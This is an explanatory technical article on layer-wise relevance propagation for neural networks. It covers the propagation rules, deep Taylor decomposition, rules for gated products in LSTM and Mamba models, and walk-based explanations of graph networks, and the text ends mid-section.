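# Relevance propagation for recurrent, graph, similarity and unsupervised models

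## What relevance propagation does in a classifier

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single predictions of a trained neural network. It passes the network's output value backwards, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the features are pixels and the shares form a heatmap over the image. Later work extended it to recurrent networks, graph networks, models that score how similar two inputs are, and clustering and anomaly detection models that were not originally built as networks.

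LRP is one of many feature attribution methods, which take a model $f$ and an input with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and give each feature a score $R_i$ for its contribution to $f(x)$. For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the obvious score is $R_i = w_i x_i$. Samek, Arras and colleagues give three reasons for this choice in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*: the scores add up to the output, they depend on both the feature's value and how the model uses it, and their sign separates evidence for the decision from evidence against it. The weight $w_i$ alone measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. It is the same for every input, so it has none of these properties.

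A network stacks many such sums. Each neuron $k$ takes the activations $a_j$ of the layer below, multiplies them by weights $w_{jk}$, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

A classifier's top layer has one neuron per class, and LRP normally explains the raw score of one of these neurons, before the step that turns scores into probabilities.

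### The backward pass and conservation

The network first runs forward as usual, and LRP stores all the activations. The output neuron then receives a relevance equal to its own score. Every neuron $k$ splits its relevance $R_k$ into messages $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ to the neurons below, and each of those adds up what it receives. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write this as two equations:

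$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

Each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, a property called conservation. Summing over a layer gives $\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$, and repeating this down to the input gives $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$.

Conservation is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) observe in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a heatmap satisfies it if it gives each of $d$ pixels the same score, $f(x)/d$, or puts the whole score on the first pixel. Bach and colleagues give a linear example in which the scores still sum to the right total, even though every feature gets the sign of the prediction, including those that counted against it. The explanation therefore depends mainly on how each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs.

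### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

The plain rule, LRP-0, divides in proportion to $z_{jk}$, the amount that input $j$ contributed to neuron $k$ in the forward pass:

$$z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}, \qquad R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}$$

Suppose an output neuron without bias has two inputs with activations 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, so the output is 1. The plain rule therefore gives the first input a relevance of 3 and the second −2. These shares correctly sum to 1, but each is larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, a neuron with relevance 1 would pass down 300 and −299.

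The epsilon rule guards against this by adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the neuron passes 2.4 and −1.6 to its inputs, for a total of 0.8, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.2. For a positive total $z$ that includes the bias $b$, Bach and colleagues show that the inputs lose a fraction $(b + \epsilon)/(z + \epsilon)$ of the relevance. The loss to the stabiliser is largest where contributions are weak or nearly cancel, so a larger $\epsilon$ leaves a sparser heatmap with only the strongest factors.

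The $b$ in that fraction is the bias, which LRP treats as one more input with activation 1. It absorbs relevance even when $\epsilon$ is zero. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its output becomes 2, and the plain rule assigns 3 and −2 to the inputs and 1 to the bias. The bias has no lower layer to pass its share to, so the inputs account for only 1 of the 2. Spreading the bias's share over the inputs restores the sum but credits them with evidence they did not supply. In most real networks, therefore, relevance is conserved except for what biases and stabilisers absorb.

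The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. It divides relevance by the same formula as the plain rule but changes the contributions, using $w_{jk}^+$, which is the weight if positive and zero otherwise:

$$z_{jk} = a_j \, (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the example's weight of 3 becomes 6 and the weight of −1 is unchanged. The contributions are now 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. These shares still sum to 1, so no relevance is lost, and they are no longer much larger than their total. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative share approaches zero.

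In image classifiers, practitioners tend to use the plain or epsilon rule near the output and the gamma rule in the lower convolutional layers, where it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still describes the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs justification.

### Why the plain rule is Gradient × Input

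A much simpler attribution multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In a ReLU network without biases, this Gradient × Input method and the plain rule give identical scores, and the proof is short. Write every relevance as an activation times a factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$, and let $z_k$ be the weighted sum inside neuron $k$. The plain rule becomes

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} \, \frac{a_k}{z_k} \, c_k$$

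The ratio is 1 for an active neuron, where $a_k = z_k$, and 0 for an inactive one, where $a_k = 0$. The factor $c_j$ is therefore the sum of $w_{jk} c_k$ over the active neurons above, which is the chain rule for derivatives in a ReLU network. The factor is 1 at the output, so at the input $c_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$ and $R_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. The scores sum to $f(x)$ because the output of such a network scales in proportion to its input.

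*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains the original proof, which also allows biases as long as they count in the denominator. In the example with a bias of 1, Gradient × Input likewise gives 3 and −2 and omits the bias's share. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for the epsilon rule in a different way. Bach and colleagues had also allowed the hyperbolic tangent, which like the ReLU is zero at zero. LRP behaves erratically with activation functions that are nonzero at zero, according to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023). The sigmoid is one such function, since it equals 0.5 at zero.

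The equivalence is a problem for the plain rule in deep networks, because their gradients are noisy. The deeper a standard feed-forward network is, the more its gradient resembles white noise, an effect that *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) named. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, illustrate it with VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changes far more quickly between frames than the score itself, and so does an explanation built on that gradient.

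Under the gamma rule, the recursion for $c_j$ keeps the form of a chain rule, but a ratio that varies smoothly with the activations replaces the on-off switch $a_k/z_k$. This reduces noise within a single backward pass. Other methods reduce it by averaging over many evaluations, which takes longer. In the review's benchmark on VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations per second. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, produced 5.8, and occlusion, which hides one patch of the image after another, produced 2.4.

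### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues supplied a derivation from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$ by its value there plus one linear term per feature:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \, (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the reference is called a root point, and the linear terms sum to the output, apart from any higher-order remainder. For a picture that a network classifies as "building", a good root point would be the same picture with only the building blurred out. Finding one in a deep network is hard because the search easily ends at an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original but has a much lower score, and the difference between the two images does not explain the classification.

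Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time, in three steps.

1. *Relevance model.* The true relevance of neuron $k$ depends on everything above it. The method replaces it by $\hat{R}_k = a_k c_k$ and treats $c_k$ as constant. At the output this is exact, with $c_k = 1$. Lower down it is an approximation, defensible because $c_k$ is a sum over many neurons and depends only weakly on any one of them.
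2. *Root point.* The method picks activations $\tilde{a}$ for the layer below at which the neuron just reaches zero.
3. *First-order terms.* The message to neuron $j$ is the linear term $(a_j - \tilde{a}_j) \, w_{jk} \, c_k$. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so there are no higher-order terms to lose.

Each choice of root point gives a propagation rule. The results for the example neuron, with activations (1, 2) and weights (3, −1), are as follows.

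| Rule | Reference point | Relevance of the two inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | 3, −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | (0.2, 0.4) | 2.4, −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma \to \infty$ | (0.67, 2) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Nearest root | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 |

At the epsilon rule's reference point, the neuron still outputs 0.2, which equals the missing relevance. The plain rule uses the origin, which is farther from the data than the other rules' reference points, and Samek and colleagues attribute the irrelevant factors in its heatmaps to that distance. In the last row, the nearest root misleadingly gives positive relevance to an input that lowered the neuron's output, because the shortest path to zero output raises that input slightly.

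Montavon and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor digit. Expanding the whole network at its nearest root lost much of the relevance, while expanding each neuron separately conserved all of it.

Researchers dispute how much the derivation guarantees. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that if the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input, the recursive expansion reduces to a form of Gradient × Input. If the roots move with the input, their movement affects the result, and the theory restricts that movement so little that it can be used to justify any explanation. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is also valid only within the region around the input where the gradient stays the same. The theory requires all roots to lie in that region, but in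 a random three-layer network, only 38.7% of the gamma rule's roots passed a test for this. The network was tiny and untrained, though Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper ones to do worse. Conservation still holds, since it follows from the algebra of the rules, but the Taylor argument can't be used as proof that a heatmap is faithful to the model, so faithfulness has to be tested.

Sixt and Landgraf also recall an earlier finding that, with rules that keep only positive contributions, the heatmap can stay the same after someone randomises the weights of the last layer. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, interpret this insensitivity as robustness. They write LRP as a product of matrices whose columns each sum to 1. With positive contributions only, every entry of the result, as a share of the output, lies between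 0 and 1, however large the weights. That keeps averages over many altered copies of an image stable. It also means that a clean heatmap is poor evidence that the upper layers influenced it much. Using the plain rule in the fully connected top layers partly helps, because the heatmap then changes with the class being explained.

### Where the recipe stops working

The method described so far assumes that neurons sum their inputs and that the network passes a single input through a series of layers. Recurrent networks break the first assumption because their memory cells multiply one neuron's output by another's. For the product $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, the first-order terms at the origin are zero, and the whole output comes from a second-order term that depends on $x$ and $y$ jointly. Gradient × Input overcounts instead, crediting each factor with the full product, so the total is twice the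 output.

Graph networks use a table of connections between nodes at every layer, not only the first, so the output is a polynomial in the connections. A backward pass that assigns relevance only to the input features doesn't show which connections mattered.

A similarity model compares two inputs, typically by taking the dot product of their internal representations. A wheel in one photograph raises the score only if the other photograph has a matching feature, so a separate heatmap for each image doesn't show which features were matched with each other.

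K-means clustering, which assigns a point to the nearest of several centres, has no neurons, and neither do many anomaly detectors. Applying relevance propagation to such a model requires first finding a neural network that computes the same function.

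## Passing relevance through the gates and memory of recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. Unrolling it over the whole sequence gives a deep network without loops that uses the same weights at every step, so relevance can flow from the output back to the first element. When the sequence is a sentence, each word enters as a vector, and the word's relevance is the sum of its vector entries' scores. The rules for feed-forward networks cover every operation in this network except the multiplications inside its cells.

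The best-known cell is the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in the 1990s to stop the training signal from fading over long sequences. At step $t$ it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{cell input} \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate} \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate} \\
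c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{memory} \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate} \\
y_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $y_{t-1}$ is the previous output, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every gate between 0 and 1. The memory keeps a fraction $f_t$ of its old content and adds a fraction $i_t$ of the new cell input, and the output gate controls how much of the result leaves the cell. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler cell that also multiplies signals by gates.

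Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, reduce all of this to three operations:

- *Linear maps*, the weighted sums inside each activation function.
- *Gated products*, $p = \sigma(v_g) \cdot \tanh(v_s)$, where $v_g$ and $v_s$ are the weighted sums that feed the gate and the signal.
- *Accumulation*, $c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + p_t$, where $p_t$ is what the cell adds to its memory at step $t$.

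The epsilon rule propagates relevance through the linear maps, and an activation function with a single input passes its relevance on unchanged. Accumulation is a sum of two terms, one of which is a product. The remaining task is to divide the relevance of a product between its two factors.

### Four rules for a product

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed the signal-take-all rule, which gives all of the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product of gate and signal close to zero, so the layer above, which divides relevance in proportion to contributions, sends that product very little. The gate's value therefore affects the explanation, but the words that set the gate receive no relevance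 through it.

In the same year, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, used a proportional rule for products in a translation model built from GRUs. Like the rule for weighted sums, it gives each factor a share of the relevance in proportion to its value. They offer no derivation, and the analogy is loose because the factors of a product, unlike the terms of a sum, do not add up to the output.

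*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2018) added the half rule, which splits relevance equally between the gate and the signal. RUDDER is a reinforcement learning method that spreads a delayed reward back over the actions that earned it. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) added a proportional rule that uses absolute values. The table below lists the four rules, where $g$ is the gate's value, $s$ is the signal's value and $R_p$ is the relevance of the product. The last column applies each rule to a gate of 0.9, a signal of −0.6 and a relevance of 1.

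| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0, 1 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s} R_p$ | $\frac{s}{g+s} R_p$ | 3, −2 |
| Absolute-value | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert} R_p$ | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Half | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ | 0.5, 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. The proportional rule has the same numerical weakness as the plain rule for sums, because a positive gate and a negative signal can nearly cancel in the denominator. In sentiment analysis experiments, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 for this rule, compared with 0.001 for the others.

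*RUDDER* argues for the proportional rule using a Taylor expansion of $x_1 x_2$ around a point $(a, a)$, with both factors positive. The first-order terms are $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$, and as $a$ shrinks to zero their ratio approaches $x_1 : x_2$, but the terms also shrink to zero. With factors of 0.9 and 0.6 and $a = 0.1$, they are 0.08 and 0.05, while the product is 0.54. Most of the remainder is a second-order term of 0.40 that belongs to both factors jointly. The expansion therefore gives the rule little support, because the rule scales up two small terms until they add up to the whole product. The version *RUDDER* settles on also rescales each factor to lie between 0 and 1, using its observed minimum and maximum.

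Papers differ on which values to put into the formulas. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* writes them with the weighted sums $v_g$ and $v_s$, before the activation functions, while *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* uses the values after activation, as the table does. The choice can greatly change the gate's share of the relevance. If $v_g = -4$ and $v_s = 1$, the gate is almost closed at 0.018 and the signal is 0.76. The absolute-value rule then gives the gate 80% of the relevance if it uses the weighted sums, and about 2% if it uses the activated values.

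Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023), in *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*, chose the activated values because the weighted sums have no bounds. Their classifier multiplies a tanh branch by a sigmoid branch to compute attention weights, which set how much each type of brain scan counts. They argue that both branches help determine the weight, so a rule that ignores the gate discards part of the explanation. They tested the maps by inverting the values of the most relevant voxels. Once the inversion covered the top 40% of relevant voxels, the classifier's performance fell more with maps made using their rule than with maps made the same way but using signal-take-all. The study had only 166 patients, 40 of them severely disabled, and the comparison also used validation data.

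### Deriving signal-take-all from a root point

Of the four rules, Arras and colleagues could derive only signal-take-all from deep Taylor decomposition. As in a feed-forward layer, they replace the true relevance of the product by a simple model with a constant factor $c_p$:

$$\hat{R}_p(v_g, v_s) = \sigma(v_g) \cdot \tanh(v_s) \cdot c_p$$

They then look for a root point. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the model is zero only where $v_s = 0$. The nearest root point leaves the gate as it is and sets the signal to zero, $(\tilde{v}_g, \tilde{v}_s) = (v_g, 0)$. The first-order terms at this point are

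$$R_g = \sigma'(v_g) \cdot \tanh(0) \cdot c_p \cdot (v_g - v_g) = 0$$

$$R_s = \sigma(v_g) \cdot \tanh'(0) \cdot c_p \cdot (v_s - 0) = \sigma(v_g) \cdot v_s \cdot c_p$$

The gate receives no relevance, and the same would be true at any other root point, because $\tanh(0)$ is zero. The signal's term is inexact because it contains $v_s$ where the relevance to be distributed contains $\tanh(v_s)$. The term is 8% too large at $v_s = 0.5$ and about twice what it should be at $v_s = 2$, where the tanh has saturated at 0.96. Signal-take-all passes on exactly $R_p$ despite this discrepancy. The derivation is exact if the cell uses the identity or a ReLU in place of the tanh, as some LSTM variants do.

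The result also depends on using the weighted sums as the variables of the expansion. If the variables were the activated values $g$ and $s$, the nearest root point of $g \cdot s$ would set the smaller factor to zero. With a gate of 0.1 and a signal of 0.8, the gate would then receive all the relevance. Because no finite input can bring a sigmoid to zero, the derivation matches the intuition that gates only control the flow of information. If the gate and signal both use sigmoids, neither factor can reach zero, and Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for that case.

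### How relevance fades with the memory

With a rule for products in place, relevance can flow back through the memory. Suppose the memory starts empty and its final value $c_T$ has relevance $R$. The plain rule divides $R$ between the latest addition $p_T$ and the retained content $f_T \, c_{T-1}$ in proportion to their values. Signal-take-all then hands the whole share of the retained content to $c_{T-1}$, and the procedure repeats one step earlier. The addition made at step $t$ ends up with

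$$R(p_t) = \Big( \prod_{\tau = t+1}^{T} f_\tau \Big) \cdot p_t \cdot \frac{R}{c_T}$$

This assumes that the cell input depends only on the current element of the sequence. In a standard LSTM, the cell input also depends on the previous output $y_{t-1}$, so some relevance also passes back to earlier time steps through that output.

For example, a cell adds 0.8 to its memory at the first step. At the second step, a forget gate of 0.5 reduces the stored value to 0.4 and the cell adds 0.3, so the memory is 0.7. If the memory's relevance is also 0.7, the second addition receives 0.3 and the retained content receives 0.4. Signal-take-all passes this 0.4 to the earlier memory, which consists entirely of the first addition. The first addition therefore receives 0.4 and the second 0.3, although the first was originally more than twice as large.

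The product of forget gates usually shrinks exponentially. With a gate of 0.5, an addition from ten steps ago keeps about a thousandth of its original weight. With a gate of 0.9, it keeps 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. The formula reproduces what happened in the forward pass, where the old content shrank by the same factor, though Arras and colleagues treat this decay as a problem for explanation. The formula does leave out the cause of the forgetting. If a late word closes the forget gate completely, the earlier words rightly lose their relevance, but the late word receives none for erasing them.

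Splitting the relevance of the forget-gate product equally, as the half rule does, would credit that word, but the rule is a poor fit for a memory that is meant to last. In the example, the gate would receive 0.2 of the 0.4 and the first addition would keep 0.2. The halving would be repeated at every step, whatever the gate's value. After ten steps, an addition that the memory had preserved perfectly would keep less than a thousandth of its relevance along the direct route, and the rest would go to the gates and whatever had set them.

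### Cells designed for the backward pass

Instead of refining the rules, one can change the cell. Arras and colleagues propose an LSTM in which each input's contribution to the memory is well defined:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a_g \, \sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1} \\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o y_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad y_t = o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t)
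\end{aligned}$$

The forget gate is fixed at 1, so an early addition to the memory keeps its full weight. The cell input $z_t$ is a scaled sigmoid and always positive, so additions can't cancel each other, and the division of relevance in the memory stays stable. The new input $x_t$ enters only through $z_t$, because the gates depend only on earlier cell outputs. The cell input no longer depends on those outputs, so all the relevance that reaches an element of the sequence must arrive through the cell input.

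A memory that can only grow tends to drift upwards even when nothing important happens. To counter this, the cell input and input gate start with negative biases, typically between −1 and −5, which keep them nearly shut by default.

An output gate can still block stored content and release it many steps later, which makes it hard to tell when an input took effect. A stricter design removes that gate too. The simplest design has no gates and sums its inputs, $c_t = z_t + c_{t-1}$, so relevance spreads over the sequence without any rule for products.

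These cells lose some of the abilities that made the LSTM useful. They can't erase their memory or subtract from it, and their gates respond to a new input only after it has passed through the memory, at least one step late. Arras and colleagues expect that the simplified cells can often solve the same problems, though a network may need more cells to do so, and they left the loss of representational power for later study. The approach also doesn't help anyone who already has a trained LSTM, because the new cell is a different model that must be trained from scratch.

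Even with these changes, one must still choose a product rule as long as the network has an input gate. In one reward-prediction task, the network stored an important event but used it only to open an input gate, so signal-take-all gave that event no relevance.

### State space models and the half rule

State space models are a newer kind of recurrent model, and their processing time grows only linearly with the length of the sequence. The best known is Mamba, whose core is the update

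$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

This resembles the LSTM's accumulation step. The matrix $\bar{A}_t$ acts like the forget gate, $\bar{B}_t$ like the input gate and $C_t$ like the output gate. All three depend on the current input, so the model can retain some elements of a sequence and drop others. Each Mamba block then multiplies the output of this update by another gate.

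In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from Gradient × Input and found three places where the total relevance changes as it passes backward through the network. They fixed each by treating part of the computation as a constant in the backward pass, which leaves the forward pass, and so the prediction, unchanged.

One is the SiLU activation function, $y = x \cdot \sigma(x)$. Its derivative has an extra term because $\sigma(x)$ also changes with $x$, so Gradient × Input adds a surplus of $\sigma'(x) \, x^2$ per unit of incoming gradient. At $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 and the surplus is 0.42, or 24% of the output. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant when taking the derivative removes the surplus, and the input then receives exactly the relevance of the output.

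In the state update, the surplus comes from the dependence of $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ on the input. MambaLRP holds all three constant, which turns the update into an ordinary weighted sum. For a state with a single entry, the relevance of $h_t$ divides as

$$R(h_{t-1}) = \frac{\bar{A}_t h_{t-1}}{\bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t} \, R(h_t), \qquad R(x_t) = \frac{\bar{B}_t x_t}{\bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t} \, R(h_t)$$

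The previous state also receives the relevance of its own output $y_{t-1}$. This is the signal-take-all rule with the three matrices as gates, and relevance fades over time for the same reason as in an LSTM. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) write out the unrolled update in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, where the contribution of $x_s$ to $y_t$ is $C_t (\bar{A}_t \cdots \bar{A}_{s+1}) \bar{B}_s x_s$. The product of transition matrices replaces the LSTM's product of forget gates.

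The gate at the end of the block gets different treatment. Its output is $y = z_A \cdot z_B$, where $z_A$ comes from the state update and $z_B$ is a SiLU of a linear map of the block's input. After the other two repairs, both factors are linear in the input, so Gradient × Input counts the product twice. MambaLRP keeps half of the product variable and holds the other half constant:

$$y = 0.5 \, (z_A \cdot z_B) + 0.5 \, [z_A \cdot z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

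Each factor then receives half of the relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues considered holding one factor constant instead. Holding $z_A$ constant would cut off the branch that carries information over long distances. Holding $z_B$ constant is signal-take-all, which did worse when they removed inputs in order of relevance. They prefer the half rule because it scales the gradient without changing its direction, whereas each alternative deletes one of the gradient's two parts.

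The argument for signal-take-all is also weaker here. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid between 0 and 1, but a SiLU gate grows without limit and can be slightly negative, so it can carry content as well as control the flow. It is also zero when its input is zero, so the product has root points on both sides and the deep Taylor derivation no longer singles out the signal. Relevance is halved only once per block, not at every time step, so the relevance of distant inputs is not wiped out as it would be in a memory.

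Stefani and colleagues use MambaLRP to compare image models' heatmaps with human gaze. They describe the method as sending all relevance along the value path and none to the gate, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested and rejected that variant.

The method takes little compute because it amounts to running Gradient × Input with some parts of the model held constant. On a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, one explanation took about 0.03 seconds, compared with almost a second for Integrated Gradients. The relevance scores summed to a value close to the model's output, apart from what the biases absorbed. For vision models, the method also uses a gamma rule for convolutions that can handle negative activations. The gamma rule brought no clear gain in language models, so the plain rule was enough for them.

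### Later rules for gates

Later papers apply both rules to other architectures. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the half rule for transformers, at the gates inside their feed-forward layers and at the input gates of the Gemma-4 language model. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, lists a rule for attention that holds the attention weights constant and sends all relevance to the values they multiply, much as MambaLRP does with the state update. Signal-take-all is still used for GRUs. For example, *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) uses it in the memory of networks that process graphs that change over time.

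*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes defining rules for elementary operations such as addition and multiplication, so that a new type of layer needs no rule of its own. Signal-take-all is awkward to state at that level because multiplication alone doesn't indicate which factor is the gate.

*LaTIM* (2025) instead decomposes Mamba's computation into interactions between pairs of tokens, the words or word pieces that the model reads. The decomposition is approximate for the standard model because of the SiLU activation. An exact version requires changing and retraining the model, as the redesigned LSTM cells do.

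The most direct challenge to MambaLRP concerns the parameters it holds constant. They determine what the model keeps and what it drops, yet no relevance passes through them. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, include them by explaining a difference: how much the score of an image exceeds that of a reference, for which they average over four images of random noise. When the factors of $y = ab$ move from reference values $a^0, b^0$ by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, their relevances are

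$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \, \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \, \Delta b$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect, and the two shares add up to the change in $y$. Both main rules are special cases of this formula. If both reference values are zero, each factor receives $\tfrac{1}{2}ab$, which is the half rule. If the signal's reference is zero but the gate's reference equals its actual value, the signal receives everything, which is the signal-take-all rule. The two rules therefore differ partly because they compare the actual input with different reference states.

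Kakati and Puhan study VMamba, an image model in which the term added to the state at each step is a product of three factors, two of them selection parameters. If they applied the two-factor rule twice, the result would depend on which two factors were grouped first. With references at zero, for instance, one factor would get half the relevance and the others a quarter each. They therefore divide the three-way term equally among all three factors and each pairwise term equally between its two, which equals the average over the three possible orders.

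Kakati and Puhan's heatmaps did better than MambaLRP's when the test replaced relevant pixels with the mean colour, but showed no clear advantage when it blurred them. The scores for the separate mechanisms add up almost exactly to the difference in output, but the effects of intervening on the mechanisms themselves did not add up in the same way. A mechanism's share of the relevance therefore does not predict the effect of switching it off.

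## Attributing a graph network's output to walks through the graph

Like recurrent cells, graph neural networks multiply quantities together, but they repeatedly multiply by the input graph itself. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms of a molecule and their bonds, or the words of a sentence and their grammatical links. The network uses the edges in every layer, so its output contains products of edges, and an explanation has to credit edges jointly. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called GNN-LRP, which divides the output among walks, which are sequences of connected nodes with one step for each layer.

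### The graph enters at every layer

A graph network keeps a vector of features for each node and updates it in each of $T$ layers. The update has two steps. In the *aggregate* step, node $K$ adds up the vectors of its neighbours $J$, each multiplied by a connection strength $\lambda_{JK}$. In the *combine* step, a small network $\mathcal{C}_t$ turns the sum into new features:

$$z_K^{(t)} = \sum_J \lambda_{JK} \, h_J^{(t-1)}, \qquad h_K^{(t)} = \mathcal{C}_t\big(z_K^{(t)}\big)$$

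The connection strengths form a matrix $\Lambda$. In the simplest case, it has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere, plus a self-connection $\lambda_{KK}$ that lets each node keep its own information. The combine step is a weight matrix followed by a ReLU in a graph convolutional network (GCN), and a multilayer network in a graph isomorphism network (GIN). After the last layer, a readout function produces the output, for example by averaging over all nodes and applying a classifier.

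Consider a path of three nodes, A–B–C, with self-connections. The network has two linear layers and one feature per node, all features, weights and connection strengths are 1, and the readout adds up the three nodes. The features go from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 3, 2) to (5, 7, 5), so the output is 17. To see how the output depends on the graph, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the self-connections, $p$ for the edge A–B and $q$ for the edge B–C. Then

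$$f = a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + 2p^2 + 2q^2 + 2ap + 2bp + 2bq + 2cq + 2pq$$

Every term is a product of two edges because the network has two layers. With ReLUs in the combine step, the output is still a polynomial of this kind as long as the same neurons stay active.

Ordinary LRP treats the graph as fixed and passes relevance down to the nodes' starting features. In this example, it gives A, B and C shares of 5, 7 and 5, which add up to the correct total. But only one of A's five units comes from A alone, and the other four depend on A's connection to B. Schnake and colleagues object that such a score may reflect a node's importance in the first layer and not in the higher ones. The score also can't distinguish a node that matters by itself from one that matters through its connections. In their synthetic experiments, every node started with the feature 1, so the output depended only on the graph,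 and scores for the starting features explained it only indirectly.

Applying Gradient × Input to the edges doesn't solve this either. It gives 4, 6 and 4 to the self-connections and 10 to each of the other edges, which adds up to 34, twice the output. The same double counting occurs with a gated product. With $T$ layers, the total would be $T$ times the output.

In chemistry the gap is easy to overlook, because many graph networks already predict a molecule's energy as a sum of atomic contributions. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (2025) points out that these contributions don't reveal whether a property is local to single atoms or arises from long chains of them. Moving one atom slightly and measuring the change in another's contribution doesn't isolate the interaction between them, because the move also changes the first atom's distance to all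 the other atoms.

### A Taylor expansion over edges

Schnake and colleagues expand the output as a function of $\Lambda$ and keep terms of order $T$. Each term belongs to a bag of edges $\mathcal{B}$, a collection of $T$ edges in which the order is irrelevant and an edge can occur more than once:

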